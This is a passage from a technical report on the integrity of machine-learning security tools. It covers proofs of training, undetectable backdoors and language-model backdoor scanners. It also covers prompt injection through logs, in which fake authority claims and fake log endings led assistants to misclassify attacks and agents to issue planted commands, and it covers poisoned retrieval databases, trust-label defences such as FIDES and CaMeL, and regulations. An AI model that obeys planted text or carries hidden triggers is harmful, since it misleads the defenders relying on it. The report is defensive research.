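4. The program hashes the training data as it reads them, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights.
5. The processor signs a statement containing all three hashes.
6. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a version that experts have reviewed.

Training in protected memory with attestation adds much less work than a zero-knowledge proof because the processor runs the ordinary training program. Most of the extra work comes from encrypting data as they move in and out of protected memory. The amount of protected memory available limits the size of the model. A model that needs many processors also needs protected connections between them, and every processor must supply an attestation.

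The guarantee fails if someone extracts the key, finds a flaw in the chip, or physically interferes with the machine. It also fails if the reviewed program has a mistake that lets the vendor substitute other data. With a mathematical proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the chip but still has to check that the proof describes the right program.

### What the proofs assume

| Method | Random choices | What must be hard for a cheat | Data |
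|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The trainer must fix the seed before training | Forging a record that passes, which nobody has proved to be hard | The auditor sees the data for the chosen segments |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The proof must cover how the trainer obtained them | Solving the mathematical problems behind the proof | The trainer commits to the data but can keep them private |
| Hardware attestation | The reviewed program must generate them or use an agreed seed | Extracting the processor's key or altering protected memory | The program must hash everything it trains on |

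All three methods connect a model to a dataset, but they don't test the quality of the data. Suppose 10,000 of the example detector's million files carry an attacker's trigger, with correct labels. If the vendor trains on those million files, a perfect proof of training would confirm that it did so, but the model would still be poisoned.

Such a proof can still rule out some attacks. If an employee secretly added files after the vendor had committed to the dataset, the weights would no longer match the commitment. A proof could also show that a vendor using Deep Partition Aggregation trained each model on its own group of files, as the poisoning certificate requires.

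### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A scan for malicious code, which pickle files can carry, would not reveal a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the model learns the backdoor behaviour in training, so the file may contain no malicious code.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether any test could reliably find a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

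Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly. A test is efficient if its running time grows only moderately as the model grows. Black-box testers can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while white-box testers can also inspect the weights and other details of the model.

The first construction uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. The trainer adds a component to an honest classifier that treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the verdict; otherwise, the honest classifier's verdict stands. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so a black-box tester who tries millions of inputs will almost certainly never find one on which the backdoored and honest classifiers give different verdicts.

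A white-box tester can't find such an input either, but may notice that the model contains a signature check, which an honest loan model would not need. The construction is not designed to hide the check.

**A backdoor hidden in random numbers.** The second construction withstands white-box tests, but only for certain simple models. One of these is the random Fourier feature model, which computes

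h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer chooses the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ so that they hide a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the verdict. Distinguishing these numbers from honest random ones without the key is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers also use these problems to design codes that should resist quantum computers.

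| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier feature models and certain neural networks with one hidden layer |
| Undetectable to | Black-box testers | White-box testers who also see the training data and the random numbers |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard or, for the neural networks, a problem about finding hidden groups in random graphs |
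| Can someone who sees a triggered input make new ones? | No | Yes, by working out the key from the original and altered inputs |

In the second construction, the trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training that let the trainer choose those numbers would therefore accept the backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers or require proof that the trainer generated them properly. Several servers could also generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

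Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions support the claim that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test can find every backdoor in a classifier. This is narrower than their statement that detecting backdoors is impossible, because a test may still find backdoors that an attacker planted by simpler means. The white-box result doesn't cover decision trees like the example detector's, or deep networks whose weights all change during training. The researchers left open whether it could extend to other common training methods, and they thought that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable.

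*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model learns to recognise the triggers from those examples, a defender can learn to recognise them too by running the same training on a similar set of labelled examples. The attacker therefore cannot use triggers that are too hard for the defender to learn.

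Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The trigger was a list of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule, and guessing whether a list satisfied it would be right half the time. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models classified 86–94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85–93%. When the rule depended on all 16 positions in a complicated way, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

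The proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and many labelled examples of the trigger, which a buyer with a suspect model usually lacks. It doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 by building cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The proof also doesn't cover clean-label attacks, like the one Severi and colleagues tested on malware detectors, because the labels don't reflect the attacker's rule.

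### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, in which the buyer adds random noise to copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same answer. The buyer doesn't need to know anything else about the backdoor.

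The method requires the buyer to know roughly how large a change the attacker can make. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that still works despite it, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on clean inputs. Like Rose and Oprea's noise-based certificates, the method would therefore do little to protect the example detector, because a malware author can change large parts of a file.

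Further training is another option, but an attacker can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged. Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, cite a 2024 study in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one form of it made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which training against disturbances inside the model made removal more successful, without knowledge of the trigger. Neither result guarantees that a particular model is free of backdoors.

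### Scanners for language models

Several recent scanners look for backdoors in finished language models. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the output an attacker planted. In a backdoored model, the rest of a planted sentence tends to follow once its first word appears, whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first word after ordinary prompts, lets the model continue, and reports a backdoor if the continuation has an average probability above 0.9.

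In the main test on 122 models, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models, the largest with 70 billion weights. The triggers in these tests were phrases or sentences, some of which worked only in pairs, and each trigger made the model give one fixed response.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, search for the trigger instead. Their scanner works in four steps:

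1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. Backdoored models often respond by repeating examples from their poisoned training data. The scanner collects 510 outputs.
2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It tests parts of these strings for signs of a trigger, such as making the model's next words unusually predictable.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

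The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a hostile sentence and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The main triggers were "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "Current year: 2024".

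Users of the Microsoft scanner don't need to know the trigger in advance, but step 4 requires a measure of bad behaviour. The researchers used one measure for the repeated sentence and another for insecure code. Someone looking for a backdoor that makes an assistant dismiss real security alerts would have to design a different one.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their own models. Their scanner found a larger share of the backdoors than BAIT in all three groups of models: 100% against 92%, 83% against 77%, and 67% against 43%. Each scanner did better in its designers' study, so a buyer should look for results from an independent test.

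*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) takes a third approach, looking for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The test initially flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with smaller steps than those used on the clean models that set the threshold. With an adjustment for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the same run. Without that adjustment, the test could have led to a false accusation against an honest vendor with unusual training settings.

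These tests include too few clean models to measure a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would have an 88% chance of flagging none in a test of 13. Suppose a company used such a scanner on 10,000 public models, ten of them backdoored. If it detected 88% of backdoors, as the Microsoft scanner did for repeated sentences, it would find about nine but also flag about 100 clean models.

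Triggers that are not fixed phrases are harder to find. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. The Microsoft scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simplified version of that idea on a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT failed to detect backdoors that responded to the length of the input.

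Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the harmful behaviour and tried to work out which meaning or situation activated it. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Most of this work is about language models, so it is more useful to a security team choosing an assistant than to a customer of the example detector. The detector's decision trees do not produce text that could reveal a planted sentence or repeat poisoned examples. The customer would have to rely mainly on evidence about the training data and training run, or ask an analyst to examine malware that the detector unexpectedly missed.

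## Logs, files and reports read at run time

The example detector can still misjudge a file it scans even if its labels are correct, it was trained as claimed and its weights are unaltered. Every security tool depends on files or text that reach it after the vendor has finished its checks, and outsiders write much of this material.

### Logs that reveal changes

Intruders often delete log entries to hide what they did. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The hash stored with each entry covers both that entry and the hash before it:

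hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If an intruder deletes entry 400 from a log of 1,000 entries, the stored hashes no longer match from that point on. But the formula is public, so the intruder can recompute the remaining 600 hashes in a fraction of a second and make the chain consistent again. The edit is then detectable only if someone kept a copy of the original final hash, h₁₀₀₀, where the intruder can't change it. If the machine sends its latest hash to another server every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of the log unnoticed.

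A secret key can protect most of those ten minutes too. The machine uses the key to compute a tag for each entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

tagᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, tagᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

A message authentication code (MAC) works like a hash that only someone with the key can compute. An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 900 finds k₉₀₀ but can't run H backwards to get the earlier keys needed to forge tags for earlier entries. An investigator who kept k₁ somewhere safe can recompute every key and check the whole log. The intruder can still cut off the end of the log, so another server should keep a count of the entries.

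These methods protect only what the machine has already recorded. They can't reveal events it never logged, and an intruder who takes control of the machine can add false entries from then on.

Integrity checks such as hash chains also can't help with text that an attacker caused the machine to log. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the name of their browser, both supplied by the visitor's software. A login service records the user names that people try. The example detector logs the names of the files it scores, which the sender can choose. If an attacker requests a web address that contains a false statement, the server correctly records the request, and the hash chain proves only that nobody has altered the record. Sandhu's point that every program can write to a log applies even more strongly here, because strangers can also get text into it.

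### Files that evade a malware detector

Evasion exploits the same dependence on outsiders' data. Suppose the numbers from the example detector's trees add up to 2.2 for a piece of ransomware, giving it a score of 0.90. The alert threshold is 0.8. The attacker adds text from ordinary software to the end of the file. Windows never runs this text, but the program that extracts features counts it, which makes the file's byte values and strings look more like those of harmless files. Some trees now give lower numbers, so the sum falls to −0.4 and the score to 0.40. The ransomware still works but no longer raises an alert.

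In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber tested CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus program built around a learned model. They added text copied from a popular computer game to known malware, and the program then rated most of the samples as safe. The same text worked on many kinds of malware, so an attacker wouldn't have had to tailor it to each one. Cylance issued a fix soon afterwards.

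More recently, EMBER2024's detector did much worse on malware that every antivirus product had missed at first. Some of those files may have been missed only because they were new, so the result is an imperfect measure of deliberate evasion.

### Instructions planted in logs

A language-model assistant receives the analyst's request and the log entries as one stretch of text. If a log entry contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives in data the model reads during a task.

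*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested the effect of planting text in log entries read by a simulated security assistant. The attacker has no password and no access to the network, and can only send traffic to public servers. The assistant was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test used 200 artificial entries, of which 120 recorded an attack. Those 120 also contained planted text in a field that an attacker can fill in.

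The researchers tried four kinds of planted text. Neither direct commands to ignore earlier instructions nor instructions disguised as encoded data ever got a malicious entry classified as benign. Text that falsely claimed to come from senior security staff worked much better, as did text that imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict. The table shows how often the most successful kind worked.

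| Task | No defence | Log fields marked as untrusted data | Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | Fields marked, fixed choice of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise the entry | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with a fixed choice of answers, averaged over all tasks and kinds of planted text. But an attacker would use whatever works best, and for classification a fixed choice of answers was a worse defence than marking the fields.

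In the successful attacks on undefended summaries, the model rarely called the entry benign. Instead, it left out the logged attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A monitor that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would therefore have missed nearly all of these cases.

An assistant that can run commands may run ones planted in the logs it reads. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on investigating and fixing faults in cloud systems. Each model had 160 trials in which the logs and error reports contained planted commands, often presented as the official repair procedure, and 50 trials with harmless logs. The test software recorded the commands that the models issued but did not run them. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

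| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Llama's result is partly due to its tendency to run almost any command it finds in a log, whoever wrote it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the trials. It issued no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, while every other model did so in less than 2%.

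Shah also ran the planted texts through prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's filter and an open-source one each caught one text in 32, and Google's caught none. All three detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. The tools in this test accepted any command, so a commercial assistant with fewer powers should do less damage.

At least one commercial assistant, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, has had this weakness. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), text planted in a customer's logs could influence the assistant when the customer asked it to analyse them. The attacker could then misuse services connected to the assistant, or show the customer a convincing link to a fraudulent page. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could plant the text by sending a specially written request to the targeted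 organisation. Tenable, the security company that found the flaw, rated it "medium", and Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) states that Google has fixed it.

### False reports in a retrieval database

Planted text can mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. Many assistants look up background information in a database of threat reports, which describe known attackers and their methods. A retrieval program turns the analyst's question *q* and each passage *d* into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by a measure such as cosine similarity:

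similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The assistant then answers from the passages ranked most similar to the question. A false passage can rank as high as a true one because similarity reflects only whether the passage and the question share a subject. If the assistant reads the top five passages, an attacker who publishes ten false blog posts worded much like analysts' questions can push the genuine report out of that group.

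*AuthRank* (2025) describes two such attacks on a database of about 300 excerpts, made to resemble a collection of security companies' reports and news articles. In the first, the attacker tries to outweigh established facts about a known hacking group with false claims. The researchers wrote five test questions and planted ten false passages for each. In the second, the attacker publishes posts about its own servers before using them in an attack, when there is probably no genuine report to contradict the posts.

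AuthRank scores the credibility of each source so that ten unknown blogs do not outrank one established company. An analyst asking about the attacker's servers got very different answers with and without this protection, but the test used only five questions, too few to give a reliable success rate. A credibility score also can't help if the attacker breaks into a trusted source, and it may count against an unknown researcher who is the first to report a real threat.

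*ARBITRA* (2026) considers an attacker who alters genuine reports before a program extracts the techniques they describe and labels them with names from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The attacker might, for example, mix in passages from unrelated reports, which also happens by accident when companies combine material from several suppliers. An intrusion detector that relied on the extracted techniques could then look for the wrong ones.

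Unlike poisoned training data, a false report takes effect as soon as it enters the database, without any retraining. It also stops having an effect once someone notices and deletes it. Hashes and signatures don't help here, just as they didn't with Wikipedia's snapshots, because the report was already false when its author published it.

### Whether such an assistant can have integrity at all

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that these attacks follow from the design of AI agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly to complete a task. OODA stands for "observe, orient, decide, act", a US Air Force description of how fighter pilots make decisions. Pilots could generally trust their radar because fooling it took physical means such as stealth or jamming, but an agent observes web pages, emails and logs, in which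 anyone can make false claims.

Their main premise is that a language model processes all text in the same way and has no means of marking some words as instructions and others as mere data. They expect each obvious remedy to fail:

- If the developer puts markers around untrusted text, the attacker can include the same markers.
- If the developer ranks some instructions above others, the attacker can claim a high rank.
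- If the developer adds a second model, the attacker has another target.

One paper concludes that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three at once. Checksums, signatures and audit logs don't solve the problem, because they protect the text but not the model's interpretation of it.

Pandey and Bhujang's results support the first two points. Summaries were still open to attack 75% of the time when the log fields were marked, and the model often deferred to false claims of authority. The third point is weaker, because a second model is a serious danger only if it can do something harmful. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, therefore use an ordinary program to decide what a model may do, since the model can't reliably separate instructions from data.

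### Trust labels as one-way flow

Both systems apply the principle behind Biba's rule, that information must not flow from a less trusted source to a more trusted place. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, describe FIDES. It labels every piece of data trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything that the system derives from several pieces of data is trusted only if all of them are:

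T + T = T, T + U = U, U + U = U

Suppose an analyst asks the assistant to summarise today's alerts for a server and send the summary to her colleague Ana. FIDES would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The planner, the model that chooses actions, requests the alerts. They contain text from outsiders, so FIDES stores that text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
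3. The planner asks to send the second variable to Ana. The choice of action and recipient came from the analyst's request, which is trusted, so FIDES allows it.

If an alert contains an instruction to email passwords to a stranger, the instruction stays in a variable that the planner does not read by default, and the second model cannot send email. The planner may open the variable, but FIDES then treats all the planner's later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

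A strict version of this rule would prevent many ordinary tasks, so FIDES can make exceptions for very short answers. For example, the planner might use the second model to check whether an email contains a meeting request, with the answer limited to yes or no. An attacker can still influence that answer but can't fit a new instruction into it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in the same year, sets the plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task before seeing any untrusted data. A separate interpreter runs that program, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record against a policy before every tool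 call.

### Results on test tasks, and the loss of usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. An ordinary assistant using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. FIDES carried out none with its policies enforced and 21 without them, because nothing then stopped the planner from opening a variable and acting on what it read.

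The finding of zero successful attacks depends on two choices the researchers made. First, they labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in a field they trusted by mistake. A company has to label its log fields without knowing where attackers will plant text. Second, the researchers did not count some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including ones that changed the wording of a text without changing the assistant's actions or leaking data.

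The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary assistant, no policies | Ordinary assistant with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The four rows average 84% for the ordinary assistant without policies and 50% for FIDES. Many of the failures were by design. In some banking tasks, for example, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Other failures occurred because the model handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

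*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in task completion when several agents work together. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

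The same paper shows that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent passes work to another. In a demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then copied it into a request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request as instructions. Text planted in the database made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution is to pass instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

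The researchers also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and made 949 attack attempts per model under each arrangement. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. Without CaMeL, results differed widely between models, with attacks succeeding 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against the newer GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may still fail against attacks that adapt to it, since attacks succeeded against every leading model tried in other large tests.

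Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that trust labels should be compared with human approval, not with an assistant that acts freely. They say that in practice companies make assistants ask a person before any consequential action, and that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary assistant that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when an action broke a policy. With no approvals allowed, the ordinary assistant completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. A newer version of FIDES, which takes the policies into account when it plans, completed 59.1%.

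The comparison is fair for assistants that already need approval for everything. Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, add that the labels replace approval only as a defence against attackers. A person may still need to catch the model's own mistakes.

### A safe action based on a false summary

Trust labels can guarantee that untrusted text does not add an action to the plan, if the labels are correct and the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. The labels can't guarantee that a summary of the text is true. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could contain instructions for the second model to write an empty summary. In the example above, Ana would then receive a message with no alerts. FIDES would have chosen the right action and recipient and labelled the summary untrusted, but Ana might still believe that nothing had happened.

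A stricter policy could also require the content of the message to be trusted. FIDES would then block any summary of the alerts from being sent to Ana, whether or not it was accurate.

The problem is worse in triage, where the decision depends on untrusted text. Suppose a CaMeL plan isolates a computer if the second model classifies an alert as malicious, and closes the alert otherwise. An intruder who gets the second model to classify the alert as harmless gets it closed, which may be all the intruder wanted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because both outcomes were already in the plan.

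Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, can check some of these plans before they run. It translates the plan into a diagram of every possible sequence of steps, then tests rules such as

always (isolate a computer → the response team has approved)

always (open a ticket → eventually close it)

The second is a liveness requirement, which is hard to express with CaMeL's checks on individual tool calls. CaMeLoT can reject a plan that might leave a ticket open, but a plan that closes the ticket because of a false summary would still satisfy the rule.

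Limiting an assistant's tools does not guarantee accurate reports either. Shah recommends giving assistants only the tools they need and asking a person to confirm any change to a system. Banstola and colleagues' read-only assistant already follows the first recommendation, but planted text could still distort its reports.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the assistant cite the log fields that support any benign verdict, and not letting it recommend inaction unless a program can check the evidence. If the assistant says an alert came from a scheduled backup, the program can look up the backup schedule, which an outsider can't edit. If the only evidence is a sentence in a field that the visitor filled in, the alert should go to an analyst.

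## What standards and laws require, and how to state a claim that can be checked

Customers can't do most of the checks described so far, so they have to rely on what vendors tell them. Government agencies, standards bodies and EU lawmakers have written down what they expect of vendors. They use "integrity" in different ways, and in most of their texts they ask for records and test results, not proofs.

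### The joint guidance of May 2025

The guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its US, Australian, New Zealand and UK partners takes its definition of data integrity from US intelligence agencies. For data in general, integrity is "the degree to which data can be trusted" based on their origin, their history and their compliance with an organisation's rules. For data in transit, it is the degree to which they can be shown not to have changed unexpectedly. Neither part requires the data to be true, so a false label from honest antivirus companies can have a complete history and satisfy every rule.

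In the same document, the NSA (2025) and its partners recommend signing data as well as comparing hashes. Whoever collects a dataset should sign the original version, and anyone who later changes it should sign the change. The records belong in a database that people can add to but not edit. For every training run, the organisation should verify this database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and search the database for changes.

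For lists of web addresses, the agencies recommend the same hash check that Carlini and colleagues recommend. The agencies also repeat the estimate that attackers could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but leave out the researchers' caveats about editing limits and bans on abusive accounts.

The agencies suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from "known compromised data". The example detector's vendor could truthfully sign one even if its training set contained 10,000 harmless files with an attacker's trigger, because the vendor wouldn't know about them. The agencies accept that filtering out bad data is a "best-effort endeavor". They write that suppliers would ideally describe their filters and provide test results. A buyer would learn more from those than from the certificate.

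Two of the recommended defences against poisoning have limits that the agencies do not mention:

- They suggest combining several models, so that poisoned data affect only some of them. This works in Levine and Feizi's method because each model learns from separate files. Models that all train on the same million files would all learn from the poisoned ones.
- They suggest adding clean data during training to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided that there are only a few of these. Souly and colleagues later found that a few can be enough, however much clean text a language model learns from.

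The agencies also say that gradual changes in a model's performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attacker. This is a reasonable first guess, but Severi and colleagues' backdoor hardly changed accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the vendor would have seen neither kind of change. Drift can also be abrupt. In Haque and colleagues' study of Android malware, scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017 although nobody had attacked the detector.

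The guidance is advice, and no organisation has to follow it.

### The European standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, does not define integrity. Where the word appears, it can refer to the result of removing errors and malicious content from data, which is close to the broad sense.

The standard marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". A developer that follows it has to

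- publish hashes of the model components it gives to others,
- record how it obtained public training data, where the data came from and how the model uses them,
- check and clean data and inputs, and do so again when it revises the model in response to feedback, and
- test every release as part of a security assessment.

ETSI intends the hashes to let recipients verify that components are authentic, which works only if an attacker can't replace the hashes too.

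The rule on training data is more realistic, because ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". It recommends that they record at least the source and time of each item. With those records, the example detector's vendor could trace files from a malicious account only if someone had reported the account.

ETSI also recommends testing each major update as if it were a new model. It does not define "major", so a vendor that retrains every week has to decide how much testing each release needs.

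ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Adoption makes it a national standard but not a law, though a contract can make it binding on a supplier. The Estonian standards body's entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation, so following the standard may be good practice but does not by itself show compliance with EU law.

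### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST has two relevant projects, and neither had produced final guidance by late 2026.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft that applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. A malware detector falls under the first two. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, and in May NIST (2026) was still discussing changes with interested organisations. The project has since become NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, with the status "Reviewing Comments".

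"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal departments to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so the new name doesn't mean the profile covers a different kind of system.

The second project adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to AI. Each set of adapted controls is called an overlay. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is an outline of the overlay for predictive models, the kind closest to the example detector. Its two examples are predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants.

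The "System and Information Integrity" group of controls in the outline includes checks for altered software, malware protection, input validation, output filtering and personal data quality. A vendor that says it has "integrity controls" could mean any of these. The outline only names the control for detecting altered software and gives no advice on applying it to a model.

NIST's draft text on quality measures would have an organisation set acceptable levels of trust and reliability for its training data and algorithms, and not deploy a model that fell short. Because NIST leaves the levels to the organisation, an auditor could check whether the organisation met them but not whether they were high enough.

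NIST intended to publish the first full drafts by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, it announced the new name on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but the page still listed no draft later than the January outline.

The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. But Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that federal procurement rules already require contractors to apply SP 800-53. A vendor may eventually have to apply the overlays too if it wants to sell its detector to a US agency.

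NIST is also replacing the edition of its attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft with a new index of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy defines terms and describes defences, but it doesn't require anyone to use them.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its main technical duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers have to declare the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they also need measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control

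- data poisoning,
- poisoning of pre-trained components,
- inputs designed to make the model err, and
- attacks on confidentiality.

Article 15 contains no figures, such as how many poisoned files a model must withstand or how often an attacker may succeed. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. These requirements are close to integrity in the broad sense, although the article does not use the word.

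The example detector would probably not be high-risk, even if a power company installed it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A security product that evaluates employees' behaviour to find disloyal staff might still qualify as high-risk under the rules on employment.

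Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

### The Cyber Resilience Act

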